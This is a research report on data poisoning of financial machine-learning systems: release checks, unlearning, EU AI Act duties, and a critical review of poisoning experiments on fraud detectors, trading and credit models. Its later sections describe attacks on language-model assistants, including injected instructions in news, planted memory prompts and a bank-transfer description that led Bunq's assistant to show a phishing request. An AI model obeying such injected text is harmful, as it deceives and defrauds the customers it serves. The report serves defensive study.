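*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes poisoning of continually updated models as largely unexplored, and found recent defences only against backdoors. It also notes that most standard defences assume only a small share of the data is poisoned. A single update can break that assumption. If the bond fund gets 20 real responses in a month, 40 false ones make up two thirds of the new evidence about it, even if they are a negligible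 share of the bank's records.

### Checks before release

The simplest safeguard is to delay training on new records. A bank can use today's data to make recommendations but keep it out of training for, say, 90 days. During that time, the bank may discover that an account was stolen, a payment may be reversed, or staff may close a fake profile. The delay also forces an attacker to keep accounts open and money invested for longer. It makes any model slower to adapt when customers' preferences change, but this matters little for a model like the one at the Royal Bank of Canada, whose labels take 90 days to complete anyway.

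A trusted test set is a collection of records that customers, suppliers and most employees cannot add to or change. For a recommender, it could consist of responses that staff have confirmed with randomly chosen customers. The bank has to test each product and segment separately, because an overall average can hide damage to one fund. If the bond fund has 200 verified responses and an acceptance rate of 80%, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so a model that predicts 65% clearly fails. With 20 responses, the sampling error is about 9 points, and the same failure could be chance. Small funds are therefore hard to protect this way too. The bank also needs to add new responses regularly, or a model will score worse for learning that customers have changed.

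The trusted set helps the bank interpret differences between the retrained model and a frozen earlier version, since the two will differ after a year even without an attack. If the retrained model predicts recent verified responses better, the differences probably reflect a real change. If the frozen version does better, the bank has a reason to look for false records added since it was frozen.

Staged release means giving a new version of the model to a small share of customers first, perhaps 5%, and comparing their responses with everyone else's. This limits how many people see a bad recommendation, and it can catch a version that makes customers refuse more offers. The bank can also weaken the feedback loop directly by picking a small share of offers at random from the products suitable for each customer, and recording which offers it chose that way. A suppressed fund then continues to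 get responses from real customers. Fake customers will receive some of these offers too, so this measure doesn't remove false responses from the data.

Keeping verified old records in the training data can also help. In Hu and Duan's image tests with ten poisoned batches, replaying stored clean examples from earlier batches worked better than only penalizing parameter changes. When the poisoning was frequent, replay did significantly worse than the penalty alone.

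Rollback replaces the current model with an earlier version. It is quick, but it works only if the bank has a version from before the attack. After a year of slow poisoning, that version is a year out of date. Rollback also leaves the false records in the database, so the model will learn from them again at the next retraining unless someone removes them.

### Removing poisoned records

The reliable way to remove poison is to delete the false records, recompute every feature derived from them and retrain from scratch. Continuing from the current parameters is not enough, because they still reflect the deleted records, and that effect only fades as new data arrive.

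Even full retraining leaves indirect effects of the poisoning. Suppose fake purchases pushed a fund up the rankings and 35 real customers bought it as a result. Their purchases are genuine, so no check for fake records will flag them, and the retrained model will learn from them that customers like the fund. A bank that logs which model version produced each recommendation can at least find the purchases that followed a corrupted version's recommendations and give them less weight.

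Fully retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning methods try to adjust a trained model so that it resembles one that never saw certain records. One approach uses the influence function from the previous section to estimate how much the records changed the parameters, then subtracts that amount. For the 47 false refusals of the bond fund, this raises the estimate from 0.648 to 0.771, compared with 0.80 after retraining without them. The adjustment puts the bond fund back in first place but removes only about four fifths of the error, because it assumes that the effects of the 47 records simply add up.

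Results for neural networks are worse. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. Although the methods had worked in other settings, they failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even when allowed a fairly large amount of computation. The researchers conclude that these methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

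Exact unlearning avoids estimates by splitting the data among separate models and averaging their outputs. Only the models trained on a false record need retraining. With 20 models, false records from 3 accounts affect at most 3 models if each customer's records all go to the same one. But 47 false refusals from 47 accounts would reach 18 of the 20 on average, so the bank would save little computation. All of these methods also require knowing which records are false.

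### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both feedback loops and data poisoning in systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Those that continue to learn in use must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Their security measures must include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. High-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, so a bank has duties concerning false records even if nobody falsified them on purpose.

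Some of the wording is hard to apply to banks. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a customer who buys a fund through his own account is authorised to do so, whatever his motive. It also does not specify whether a model that the bank retrains every month "continues to learn". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

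Many financial models fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. Several law firms have summarised what the guidelines mean for finance. William Fry's *high risk ai in financial services* covers credit and insurance, McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains the exception for fraud detection, and DLA Piper (2026) discusses money-laundering checks and capital models.

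| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Assessing an individual's creditworthiness, including for mortgages | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | Yes |
| Pricing credit, with no assessment of creditworthiness | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, by an explicit exception |
| Money-laundering checks | Usually not |
| Calculating a bank's capital requirements | Usually not |
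| Recommending funds or shares | Not listed |

McCann FitzGerald stresses that only the listed uses count, so a fund recommender is probably outside Article 15 even though it is exposed to the same attacks. William Fry notes that a credit-scoring system stays on the list even if it has other functions, so a loan recommender is covered if it also assesses the customer's creditworthiness. These boundaries could still change. According to Slaughter and May's *guidelines on how to comply with high risk ai finally published*, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, and there was no formal timetable for adopting it.

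The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, a change that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A private bank's system already in service on 2 December 2027 is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Routine retraining on new records may not count as a design change, so a credit model launched in November 2027 could keep learning for years without falling under Article 15.

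Banks also have little technical guidance on what would satisfy the article. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Providers will have to monitor their systems after release. Steptoe's *eu ai act amendments enter into force* says the Commission must publish guidance on this, with a template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027.

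In the United States, the Treasury's 2026 risk framework for financial firms and NIST's work on attacks against machine learning address some of the same issues. Both are guidance and create no legal duty comparable to the one in Article 15.

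## What poisoning experiments on financial data have measured

Most of the evidence so far has come from worked examples or from data about films, books and images. Researchers have also run a few experiments on financial records, including insurance claims, share prices, card purchases, bank transfers and loan applications. Some of these experiments corrupt a model's training data, while others change only the inputs to a finished model (prediction-time corruption) and so provide much less evidence about poisoning.

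### Random label flips in insurance claims

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, trained a random forest to detect fraud in 1,000,000 insurance claims, then flipped 5% of the labels at random and retrained it. An attacker would need write access to other people's claims to do this, but no knowledge of the model. Recall, the share of frauds the model catches, fell from 88% to 47%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, fell from 79% to 38%. The share of honest claims flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.8%, and accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%.

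These figures cannot all be right. If recall is 47% and the model flags 2.8% of honest claims, precision can be 38% only if about 3.5% of claims are fraudulent, and accuracy would then be about 95%. The figures for the clean model conflict in the same way.

The large fall in recall is also hard to explain. Random flips at a rate of 5% move a predicted fraud probability of 0.90 to 0.86, and every probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5. A model that averaged the labels would therefore catch as many frauds as before. The forest may have memorised some of the false labels, but the test data may also have contained them, because the paper describes poisoning the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

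Suppose the test data had 10,000 claims, 300 of them fraudulent. Flipping 5% of the labels would relabel 15 frauds as honest and 485 honest claims as fraudulent, leaving 770 claims labeled as fraud. An undamaged model that still catches 88% of the real frauds would flag about 253 of those 770 claims. Its measured recall would fall from 88% to 33% solely because the test labels had changed.

The number of labels changed is also unclear, because the paper describes flips in both classes in one place and flips of fraud labels only in another. The abstract reports that defences such as anomaly detection restored 15–20% of accuracy on average, but the results include no test of a defence. The recall figures are therefore weak evidence of how much damage 5% poisoning does.

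### Chosen label flips in share price forecasts

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, trained a small neural network on daily prices of Google shares from 2006 to 2014. The network took 30 days of price changes as input and predicted whether to buy or sell, based on where the price would be 14 days later. To poison the training data, they first used a clean model to simulate a trade for every 30-day window in it. They then flipped the labels of the 10% of windows whose trades made the least money and trained a new model.

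The clean model loses money on a window when it trades in the wrong direction. Flipping that window's label makes the label match the wrong trade, so a model trained on the flipped labels learns to repeat the clean model's most expensive errors.

In a simulation on later prices, the clean model made a profit of $2,748 and the poisoned model lost $915, a 133% fall in profit. Accuracy fell only slightly, because it counts every prediction equally and the attack concentrated on the predictions where errors lost the most money.

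The log loss rose from 2.65 to 5.8. If these are averages per prediction, as is usual, even the clean model's probabilities were very poor, since a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.69. Chance also affected the results. Another clean model in the same paper, trained from different random starting values, had a log loss of 4.95. The two clean models therefore differed by 2.3, compared with about 3.2 between the clean and poisoned models.

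The attack requires an insider or intruder who can read the training data and change its labels. Gallagher and colleagues tested it on only one share and did not test any defences. They also attacked trained models by altering recent prices, which cut profits too. But in practice an attacker would have to move the market price to do that, whereas changing stored labels requires no trading.

### Why random and chosen flips need equal budgets

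Kure and colleagues' results for 5% random flips are hard to compare with Gallagher and colleagues' results for 10% chosen flips, because the experiments used different data, models and measures of harm. The number of flips also differs more than the percentages suggest. If Kure and colleagues flipped 5% of all labels, they changed 50,000, while 10% of the Google windows is only about 200.

Gallagher and colleagues did not test how much the choice of labels matters. To do so, they would have needed to flip the same number of labels at random in the same data and retrain the same model. Suppose flipping 10% of the labels at random had reduced the profit on Google shares from $2,748 to $1,000. Choosing the labels would then account for $1,915 of the actual $3,663 fall. If random flips had produced a loss of $900, choosing the labels would account for only $15, which would mean the model can't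 tolerate wrong labels of any kind. The test would need many random selections, because one set of 200 labels might happen to include several expensive trades.

The comparison also matters for defence, because a bank gains a lot from keeping its training data and model secret only if chosen flips do far more damage than random ones. If the damage is about the same, the bank should concentrate on limiting who can change labels. Outside finance, Khan and Misri's test on customer messages did use equal budgets, and consistent errors reduced accuracy about twice as much as scattered ones.

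### False purchases added to a customer's history

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks that corrupt records at prediction time, so its results don't measure poisoning. They are still relevant because the models use the same kind of records as a bank's recommender. The four datasets, from three financial institutions, list each customer's transactions in order, with a merchant category, such as drugstore or cash machine, and an amount. Neural networks used these lists to predict a customer's age group, whether the customer would leave, and whether they would default on a loan.

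In the main tests, the attacker couldn't see the target model. The researchers trained the target on 65% of the data and gave the attacker a substitute model trained on the other 35%. The attacker then looked for changes to a customer's history that altered the substitute's prediction, and tried them on the target. Some methods replaced existing transactions, while others only added new ones at the end, which is more realistic because a customer can make another purchase but can't change past transactions.

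The paper's main measure, "adversarial accuracy", is by its formula the share of predictions that stay the same after the attack, whether or not they were correct. For loan default, the model's ordinary accuracy was 0.86, and adversarial accuracy ranged from 0.78 for the weakest method to 0.44 for the strongest. The attacks therefore changed between 22% and 56% of the predictions. After the strongest attack, true accuracy could have been between 30% and 58%, depending on how many of the changed predictions had been wrong before.

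The strongest method against the default model calculates which merchant categories would most change the substitute's prediction and adds transactions in those categories. The table gives its results on all four datasets. In the "same design" column, the target and the substitute are the same type of network.

| Prediction | Transactions added | Predictions changed, same design | Predictions changed, different design | Detector's accuracy |
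|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 4 | 53% | 70% | 100% |
| Age group, second dataset | 4 | 81% | 20% | 99.5% |
| Customer leaves | 4 | 54% | 57% | 99.1% |
| Loan default | 6 | 56% | 36% | 100% |

Fursov and colleagues conclude that attacks become markedly weaker when the substitute model has a different design from the target. That is true of the second age dataset and of loan default, but on the other two datasets this method changed more predictions than it did when the designs matched. The comparison changed both the target model and the substitute, so the mismatch between them may not explain all the differences. With full access to the loan-default model, the same method changed 86% of predictions.

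None of the listed attacks adds transactions chosen at random, so it is unclear how much the calculation contributed. In the first age dataset, the model chose the correct age group out of four only 56% of the time. The attacks changed at least half of its predictions while reducing its confidence by only 4 to 9 percentage points on average. Many predictions may therefore have been close to a tie, and a few ordinary purchases might also have changed them.

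On the first age dataset, raising the limit on the amount spent from 300 to 100,000 did not consistently make the attack stronger. The researchers suggest that the model relied mainly on merchant categories. An attacker might therefore need only small purchases, though a model that gave amounts more weight could behave differently.

The last column of the table comes from a second neural network, trained to distinguish altered histories from real ones. Half of the test histories were altered, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The network detected added transactions almost perfectly, probably because the attack kept using the same few merchant categories. On the first age dataset, the attack used only 8% of the available categories.

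The detector's accuracy dropped to between 42% and 66%, little better than guessing, when the attacker replaced existing transactions with plausible ones suggested by a language model trained on purchase histories. For loan default, this attack was also the weakest, changing 22% of predictions.

Even the high accuracy in detecting added transactions may be less useful in a bank, where altered histories would be rare. If one history in 1,000 were altered, a detector that was right 99% of the time would raise about ten false alarms for every altered history it caught.

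Fursov and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. On the second age dataset, about 15,000 such examples made the model resistant to most of the attacks. The plausible replacements still worked, though less well.

### Fraud detectors that learn from the frauds they miss

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), by Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, simulates an attack that is closer to real poisoning because the attacker can't edit any labels. A criminal controls the online banking of 30 customers and sends transfers that imitate each victim's usual amounts and times. If the bank's fraud detector accepts a transfer, the bank stores it as legitimate and later trains the detector on it. The criminal then tries larger amounts.

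The data came from an Italian bank and covered 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. About 1% of the transfers were frauds, almost all of them artificial. The researchers spent two months attacking six detectors, which were retrained every one or two weeks. The least informed attacker knew nothing about the detector and tested each transfer on a substitute, while the most informed had an exact copy of the detector.

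The table shows how much the attacker stole on average over three runs. The attacker used the strategy that raised amounts fastest, and the detectors were retrained every two weeks. The defence is described below.

| Detector | No knowledge | No knowledge, with defence | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
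| Forest with anomaly detector | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |

When the attacker had limited knowledge, the false records were accepted frauds that made up only 0.011–0.024% of all transfers, or about 55 to 114 transfers. The bank's detectors stopped the attack on 53–91% of the victims, but often only after several frauds had succeeded.

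It is hard to tell how much of the theft was due to poisoning, because none of the four experiments included a run without retraining. An attacker who gets a fraud past the detector takes the money even if the bank never retrains. The detectors also use features such as the total amount a customer has sent in the past week. An accepted fraud changes those features, a form of prediction-time corruption that may make the next fraud look more normal to the same model.

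Paladini and colleagues found no substantial overall difference between retraining weekly and retraining every two weeks. If poisoning caused most of the damage, twice as many retraining rounds should have changed the result noticeably. The exception was the neural network attacked with full knowledge, where weekly retraining almost doubled the theft. This suggests that poisoning mattered in that case and that simple evasion may explain much of the rest.

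Other conditions favoured the attacker. Even the attacker with no knowledge of the detector had a large set of real transfers from the same bank to train the substitute on, which the researchers admit would be difficult to get. In the simulation, victims also never notice missing money and complain, so only the detector can catch a fraud. In practice, a complaint would let the bank correct the label before or after the next retraining. The detectors, however, were unusually strict, which made the attack harder. They flagged 4–9% of legitimate transfers, and roughly eight or nine out of ten alarms were false.

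The defence adds artificial frauds to the training data. To make them, it takes random legitimate transfers and changes details such as the recipient and internet connection, but not the amount or time. It keeps the altered transfers that the current detector classifies as legitimate and labels them "fraud". This mainly helped detectors stop the attacker's first transfers, before they could become false training records. It was less effective against later transfers, once a fraud had entered the data.

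Better protection came with more false alarms, which rose by 13–83% depending on the detector. The forest with the anomaly detector benefited little from the defence, and under one attack strategy its losses were 32% higher with the defence than without it. Small differences like this may be due to chance, since each run used a new set of 30 victims.

Paladini and colleagues also tried removing unusual records before training, but this did not consistently help. This is to be expected, because the false records imitate the victims' normal payments.

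*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's master's thesis at the same university, extended the attack to eight detectors. Ventura combined several models into one substitute and gave the attacker control over more details of each transfer. An attacker with full knowledge and a cautious strategy stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from 15 victims through transfers within Italy, but only about €70,000 to €175,000 through transfers abroad, which look more suspicious. The largest sum is roughly €167,000 per victim, so it depends on finding wealthy customers who don't check their accounts for up to eight weeks.

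When Ventura's attacker had partial knowledge, it was detected for at most half of the victims. In Monti's earlier work at the university, the detection rate was always above 58%. Better attack methods can therefore make a defence look weaker even if the bank's system hasn't changed, and testing against one attack gives only a rough idea of how safe a detector is.

### Adversarial training in peer-to-peer lending

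Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) examined that problem directly in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, using loans from Lending Club, the US platform whose data Tiwari also used. They tested logistic regression and two kinds of neural network against four methods of altering the details that applicants can change themselves. Three of the methods calculate small changes that push the model towards a different decision. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, corrupts values without using the model.

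Adversarial training gave strong protection against the attack method used in training and good protection against similar ones, but models trained only on calculated changes had little protection against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on a mixture of methods gave the most balanced protection without reducing performance on unaltered applications. The researchers conclude that testing one attack against a matching defence overstates how safe a model is.

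This study doesn't show whether adversarial training protects against poisoning, because the attacker alters applications submitted to a trained model, not the model's training data. The defence adds altered records to the training data, but the lender creates them and labels them correctly. A poisoned record comes without a correct label from the lender, who doesn't know the record is false.

False applications could still poison a model later, if the lender trains on them, though Niewzwaag and colleagues did not test this. Suppose 100 honest applicants report an income of €60,000 and five of them default. Another 20 applicants earn much less but also report €60,000, and four of them default. If the lender grants all these loans and trains on the results, the default rate for that reported income rises from 5% to 7.5%, and future honest applicants who report it look riskier.

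Economic conditions may also affect how much damage false inputs do. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) reports that prediction-time attacks on credit models did 1.97 times as much damage in periods of high market volatility as in calm ones. However, before the attack the models separated good and bad borrowers almost perfectly, which real credit models rarely do. One of the features may have given away the outcome, so the result may not apply to ordinary lending.

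### The missing experiment on financial recommenders

None of these experiments tests poisoning on a model that recommends financial products. The poisoning studies listed by Zeng and colleagues cover trading, fraud, credit, money laundering and identity checks, and the experiment on cloud services comes closest to a product recommender. The survey may have missed a study of financial recommenders, since its example search terms do not include recommendation. But there is very little direct evidence, if any, so conclusions about these recommenders have to rely on evidence from related systems.

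False labels probably arise in recommenders the same way they do in the Milan experiments. A fraud detector that accepts a fraudulent transfer labels it as legitimate, and a recommender that records a fake customer's purchase labels it as a real preference. An attacker can cause either error without access to the database. Recommenders may be more exposed, because a fraud victim has a reason to report a fraudulent transfer, whereas no one is likely to report a fake customer's refusal of a bond fund.

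Gallagher and colleagues' contrast between accuracy and profit is also relevant to recommenders, because a recommender can predict most purchases as well as it did before poisoning and still recommend one poor fund to many customers.

Fursov and colleagues' results apply most directly to recommenders that process a customer's transactions in order. Adding a few purchases may immediately change such a model's recommendations for that customer. The results provide little evidence about matrix factorisation, which ignores the order of purchases, or about the effect on other customers.

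The largest gap in the financial experiments is that they don't measure how false records affect other people. In the Milan work, the false records and the thefts concern the same victims, and in the lending study each applicant changes the decision on their own application. An issuer promoting a fund wants a few fake customers to change what the model recommends to thousands of real ones. Only the experiments with films, books and similar products have measured this effect.

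The poisoning budgets in these experiments don't transfer well to recommendation models either. Kure et al. and Gallagher et al. changed existing labels, but a bank's customers can't change the labels on other people's records. Fraud is also rare, so random flips can easily create more false fraud cases than there are real ones. If 80% of customers accept an offer, flipping labels at the same rate leaves most recorded acceptances true. Such flips could do more harm in a model that predicts rare purchases.

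A bank can't assume that the model that best resists one kind of attack on fraud detection will be the safest recommender. In the Milan tests, random forests lost less money than logistic regression. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* reports that, in an experiment on an online shop's fraud detector, complex models were more vulnerable to backdoors, while simple models were more vulnerable to attacks that reduce overall performance.

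Researchers could fill much of this gap with the public FAR-Trans dataset. They could add 29 fake customers (0.1% of the number of real ones), retrain several recommenders and count how many real customers then see a chosen fund in their top ten. To separate the attack's effect from chance, they would also need to retrain with 29 randomly generated customers instead, and on the original data with different random starting values. An experiment with offers and refusals would need other data, because FAR-Trans records purchases and sales but not the products customers declined.

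## Conflicting records in financial assistants built on language models

A fraud detector or a matrix factorisation model turns records into numbers before it uses them. A language model can read the records as text each time it answers. FLARKO, the recommender by Spadea and Seneviratne, reads a customer's transactions this way. Other assistants also read documents found by a search, or notes saved from earlier conversations, which developers call memories. A false record in any of these sources causes prediction-time corruption, so it can change the next answer. The effect can outlast the record if the assistant has copied the false content into its memory.

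### False facts and hidden instructions

A language model may treat false text in a record as fact, as when a payment falsely marked "salary" makes a customer look richer. It may also follow text in a record as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The two problems need different defences, because a model that refuses every instruction in a payment reference will still treat the false salary as real.

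Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, compared the effects of false information and injected instructions on an automated trader that decided whether to buy, sell or hold 15 US shares. The trader ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. They added one item at a time to the trader's news and counted how often its decision changed. False information changed 62% of decisions, while text that tried to override the trader's instructions changed 14%. They attribute this to the trader's job of acting on news, which lets it act on false news without breaking any of its rules. The gap is slightly exaggerated because one of the four kinds of instruction targeted software tools the trader lacked. Without that kind, the figure for instructions is 16%.

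The trader also responded to how a claim was presented. In one small test on a single share, a false report changed the decision every time, but never after the researchers removed its named source or its urgent wording. A false entry in a bank's database may be convincing for a similar reason, since the bank's software displays it in the same format as the true ones.

### A false comment beside true records

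*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how four fast decision models respond when someone adds a false comment next to true records that remain visible. These models choose from a list of options and return a probability for each without writing out any reasoning. The four were Jev 1.13 and Jev 1.14 from TypeSafe AI, OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1.

The test consisted of 1,440 synthetic web pages, each with a few numbers and two to four answer buttons. The pages covered six kinds of calculation at eight levels of difficulty, with 30 tasks for each kind at each level. Every page came in three versions that differed only in whether a comment from an outside person was harmless, stated a false conclusion or gave a false interpretation.

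In one task, A is 2, B is 3, and the user asks whether A is larger. The false conclusion is that A is larger, while the false interpretation is that A stands for −2 and B for −3, from which the model can work out the wrong answer. In a bank, a false conclusion might be a note with the wrong total for a customer's deposits, and a false interpretation might be one saying that the deposits are recorded in thousands of euros when they are in euros.

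The table shows how often each false comment led the model to the attacker's chosen wrong answer, and the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on each version of the page.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | False conclusion succeeds | False interpretation succeeds | ECE, no attack | ECE, false conclusion | ECE, false interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% | 62.5% | 60.7% | 0.022 | 0.472 | 0.411 |
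| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% | 18.9% | 70.6% | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.528 |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% | 63.0% | 42.7% | 0.034 | 0.457 | 0.118 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% | 56.7% | 56.0% | 0.033 | 0.469 | 0.386 |

Without an attack, the models averaged 91.0% accuracy. When the attacker had two attempts at each task, each with a different false comment, at least one succeeded in 81.2% of tasks. Individually, false conclusions succeeded 50% of the time and false interpretations 57%. The models would have failed some of these tasks anyway, especially Luna Decisions, which failed 21% of them without an attack.

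Comments that stated a false conclusion succeeded more often on hard tasks, where the models could not easily check the answer. Comments that gave a false interpretation succeeded more often on easy tasks, because the models reliably did the arithmetic on the false numbers. Jev 1.14 was misled by false conclusions much less often than the previous version, but by false interpretations more often, so a bank that tested an update against only one kind of comment could misjudge its safety.

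### Why a confidence threshold failed

The average ECE rose from 0.026 without an attack to 0.367 with false conclusions and 0.361 with false interpretations. A bank might try to limit the damage by acting only on confident answers and sending the rest to staff. This works well on clean pages, where Jev 1.13 gave 1,251 answers with a probability of at least 0.8 and only nine were wrong.

On the 1,440 poisoned tasks, where the pages contained false conclusions, Jev 1.13 gave 530 correct answers and 910 wrong ones. The same threshold let through 924 of these answers, 75% of them wrong. Raising it to 0.95 left 484 answers, 96% of them wrong, because the stricter threshold kept only 20 of the correct answers but about half of the wrong ones.

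The threshold removed mostly right answers because a false comment usually lowered the model's confidence even when it did not change its answer. Across the four models, the probability of the right answer fell in 87–99% of the tasks they had solved without an attack. But when a model accepted the comment, it was often very confident in the wrong answer. There were exceptions, such as when false interpretations misled Luna Decisions on tasks it had previously solved. It gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.8 or more in only 16% of these errors, so a threshold would have caught most of them.

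### How much brief reasoning helps

Li and colleagues then compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a chat model that has the same base model and can reason before it answers. They used 48 of the tasks, one for each kind of calculation at each level of difficulty, and told both models to weigh outside comments cautiously against the original records. With two false comments per task, they tested each setup on 96 poisoned pages.

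| Setup | Correct, no attack | Correct, poisoned | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 77.08% | 38.54% | 0.29 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 87.50% | 68.75% | 1.19 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, brief reasoning | 100% | 95.83% | 1.94 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, most reasoning tested | 100% | 98.96% | 1.87 s |

With brief reasoning, averaging 28 tokens (words or parts of words), the chat model gave 92 correct answers out of 96, compared with 37 for Luna Decisions. Of this 57-percentage-point gain, 30 points came from switching to the chat model without reasoning, and 27 came from adding reasoning. Switching also caused more than half of the delay. The researchers conclude that fast models give up the little deliberation they need to reject a false claim, but reasoning accounts for less than half of the gain.

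The prompt also affected the scores. Without the advice to be cautious, brief reasoning scored 83.33% and Luna Decisions 29.17%. An extra 1.7 seconds makes almost no difference to a bank recommending a fund, but it could matter for decisions that have to be immediate, such as approving a card payment.

### From arithmetic to financial advice

Every task in this benchmark has one right answer, and the model can work it out from true numbers on the same page. Reasoning helps because it lets the model check the comment against those numbers. A bank's assistant often has no reliable figures to check a record against. If a forged payslip is the only evidence of a customer's income, the recommendation will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. The question of which fund suits a customer also has no exact answer, so it is harder to tell when a false record has caused an error.

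Wang and Saxena found that reasoning did less to protect their automated trader. They tested five of their strongest attacks on GPT-5, a reasoning model, using five shares. It changed its decision in 45% of the tests, about as often as the older GPT-4o. They argue that reasoning helps a model notice inconsistencies in its prompt, but that only outside evidence can expose an invented event. The results only partly support this, because a fake panel of price indicators misled GPT-5 in 60% of tests even though the real indicators were in the same prompt. The fake panel never misled GPT-4o, but this difference could be due to chance, since the tests used only one panel and five shares. Newer models may do better than either.

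In financial advice, a single field in a customer's profile can also outweigh all the others, a weakness that arithmetic tasks cannot reveal. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models for portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, then fitted simpler models to the answers to see which facts predicted them. In most cases, the client's stated risk tolerance had 57–88% of the predictive weight, while income had very little. The answers of GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, depended on a wider range of facts.

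In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) changed only the answer about risk in the financial profiles they gave to seven models. The profiles came from 800 real US households in a survey that asked the same people about risk in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% of people in the survey changed their answer. A changed answer moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, while asking a model the same question twice moved it by no more than about 4 points. The study did not involve an attack, but an attacker who altered the risk field would get the same effect from one false record.

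### Recommendations planted in memory

Saved memories can make an instruction look like a fact. An assistant may follow a hidden instruction once, save a note as a result, and treat that note as the user's own preference in every later conversation. The false record persists without any change to the model's parameters.

Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies were already trying this for advertising. Its security researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance. Most were behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. One prompt promoted a financial blog as a source on cryptocurrency.

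All the companies were real businesses, not criminal groups, which fits the view that the most likely attacker has a product to sell. However, the counts only measure attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The harm it describes, such as a business owner losing the company's reserves on bad advice, is hypothetical.

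Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of corrupted memory in *TradeTrap*. They added invented trades to the files in which two automated traders stored their holdings, then replayed a month of prices for about 100 US shares. The return of the trader that chose its own tools fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the return of the one that followed fixed steps fell from 0.99% to −0.17%.

These figures cover only one month, so chance may explain part of the difference, and they leave out trading costs. In a related test, the researchers falsified the list of holdings that each trader received when it checked its account. The first trader's return rose to 9.83% because it kept buying a share that the list showed it did not own, and the price went up. The second lost 61% by repeatedly selling a share that the list showed it still held. Both attacks require access to the trader's files or software,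 which an ordinary bank customer does not have.

### A bank transfer that an assistant read as an instruction

Sending a payment is a much easier way to get text to a bank's assistant. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of this on Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, the security firm that carried out the test, and this report relies only on their account of it.

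The testers sent two cents to a customer's account, with specially written text in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it retrieved the description with the other data and followed it as an instruction. The assistant then showed a fraudulent request to confirm the customer's identity that appeared to come from the bank. The transfer was real, so a check for false transactions would have found nothing wrong.

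Bunq already had filters for hidden instructions, but this text looked like ordinary transaction data when they examined it alone. Vissers and Van hamme say they and the bank confirmed that the fixes worked. They don't say how many attempts the attack took or how often it succeeded, and they report no attack on real customers. Their firm sells protection against this kind of attack. Still, the case shows that a stranger could get text to a bank's assistant by sending a small transfer. The test produced a phishing message, not a product recommendation, but the same method could deliver text that promotes a fund.

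### How models handle sources that disagree

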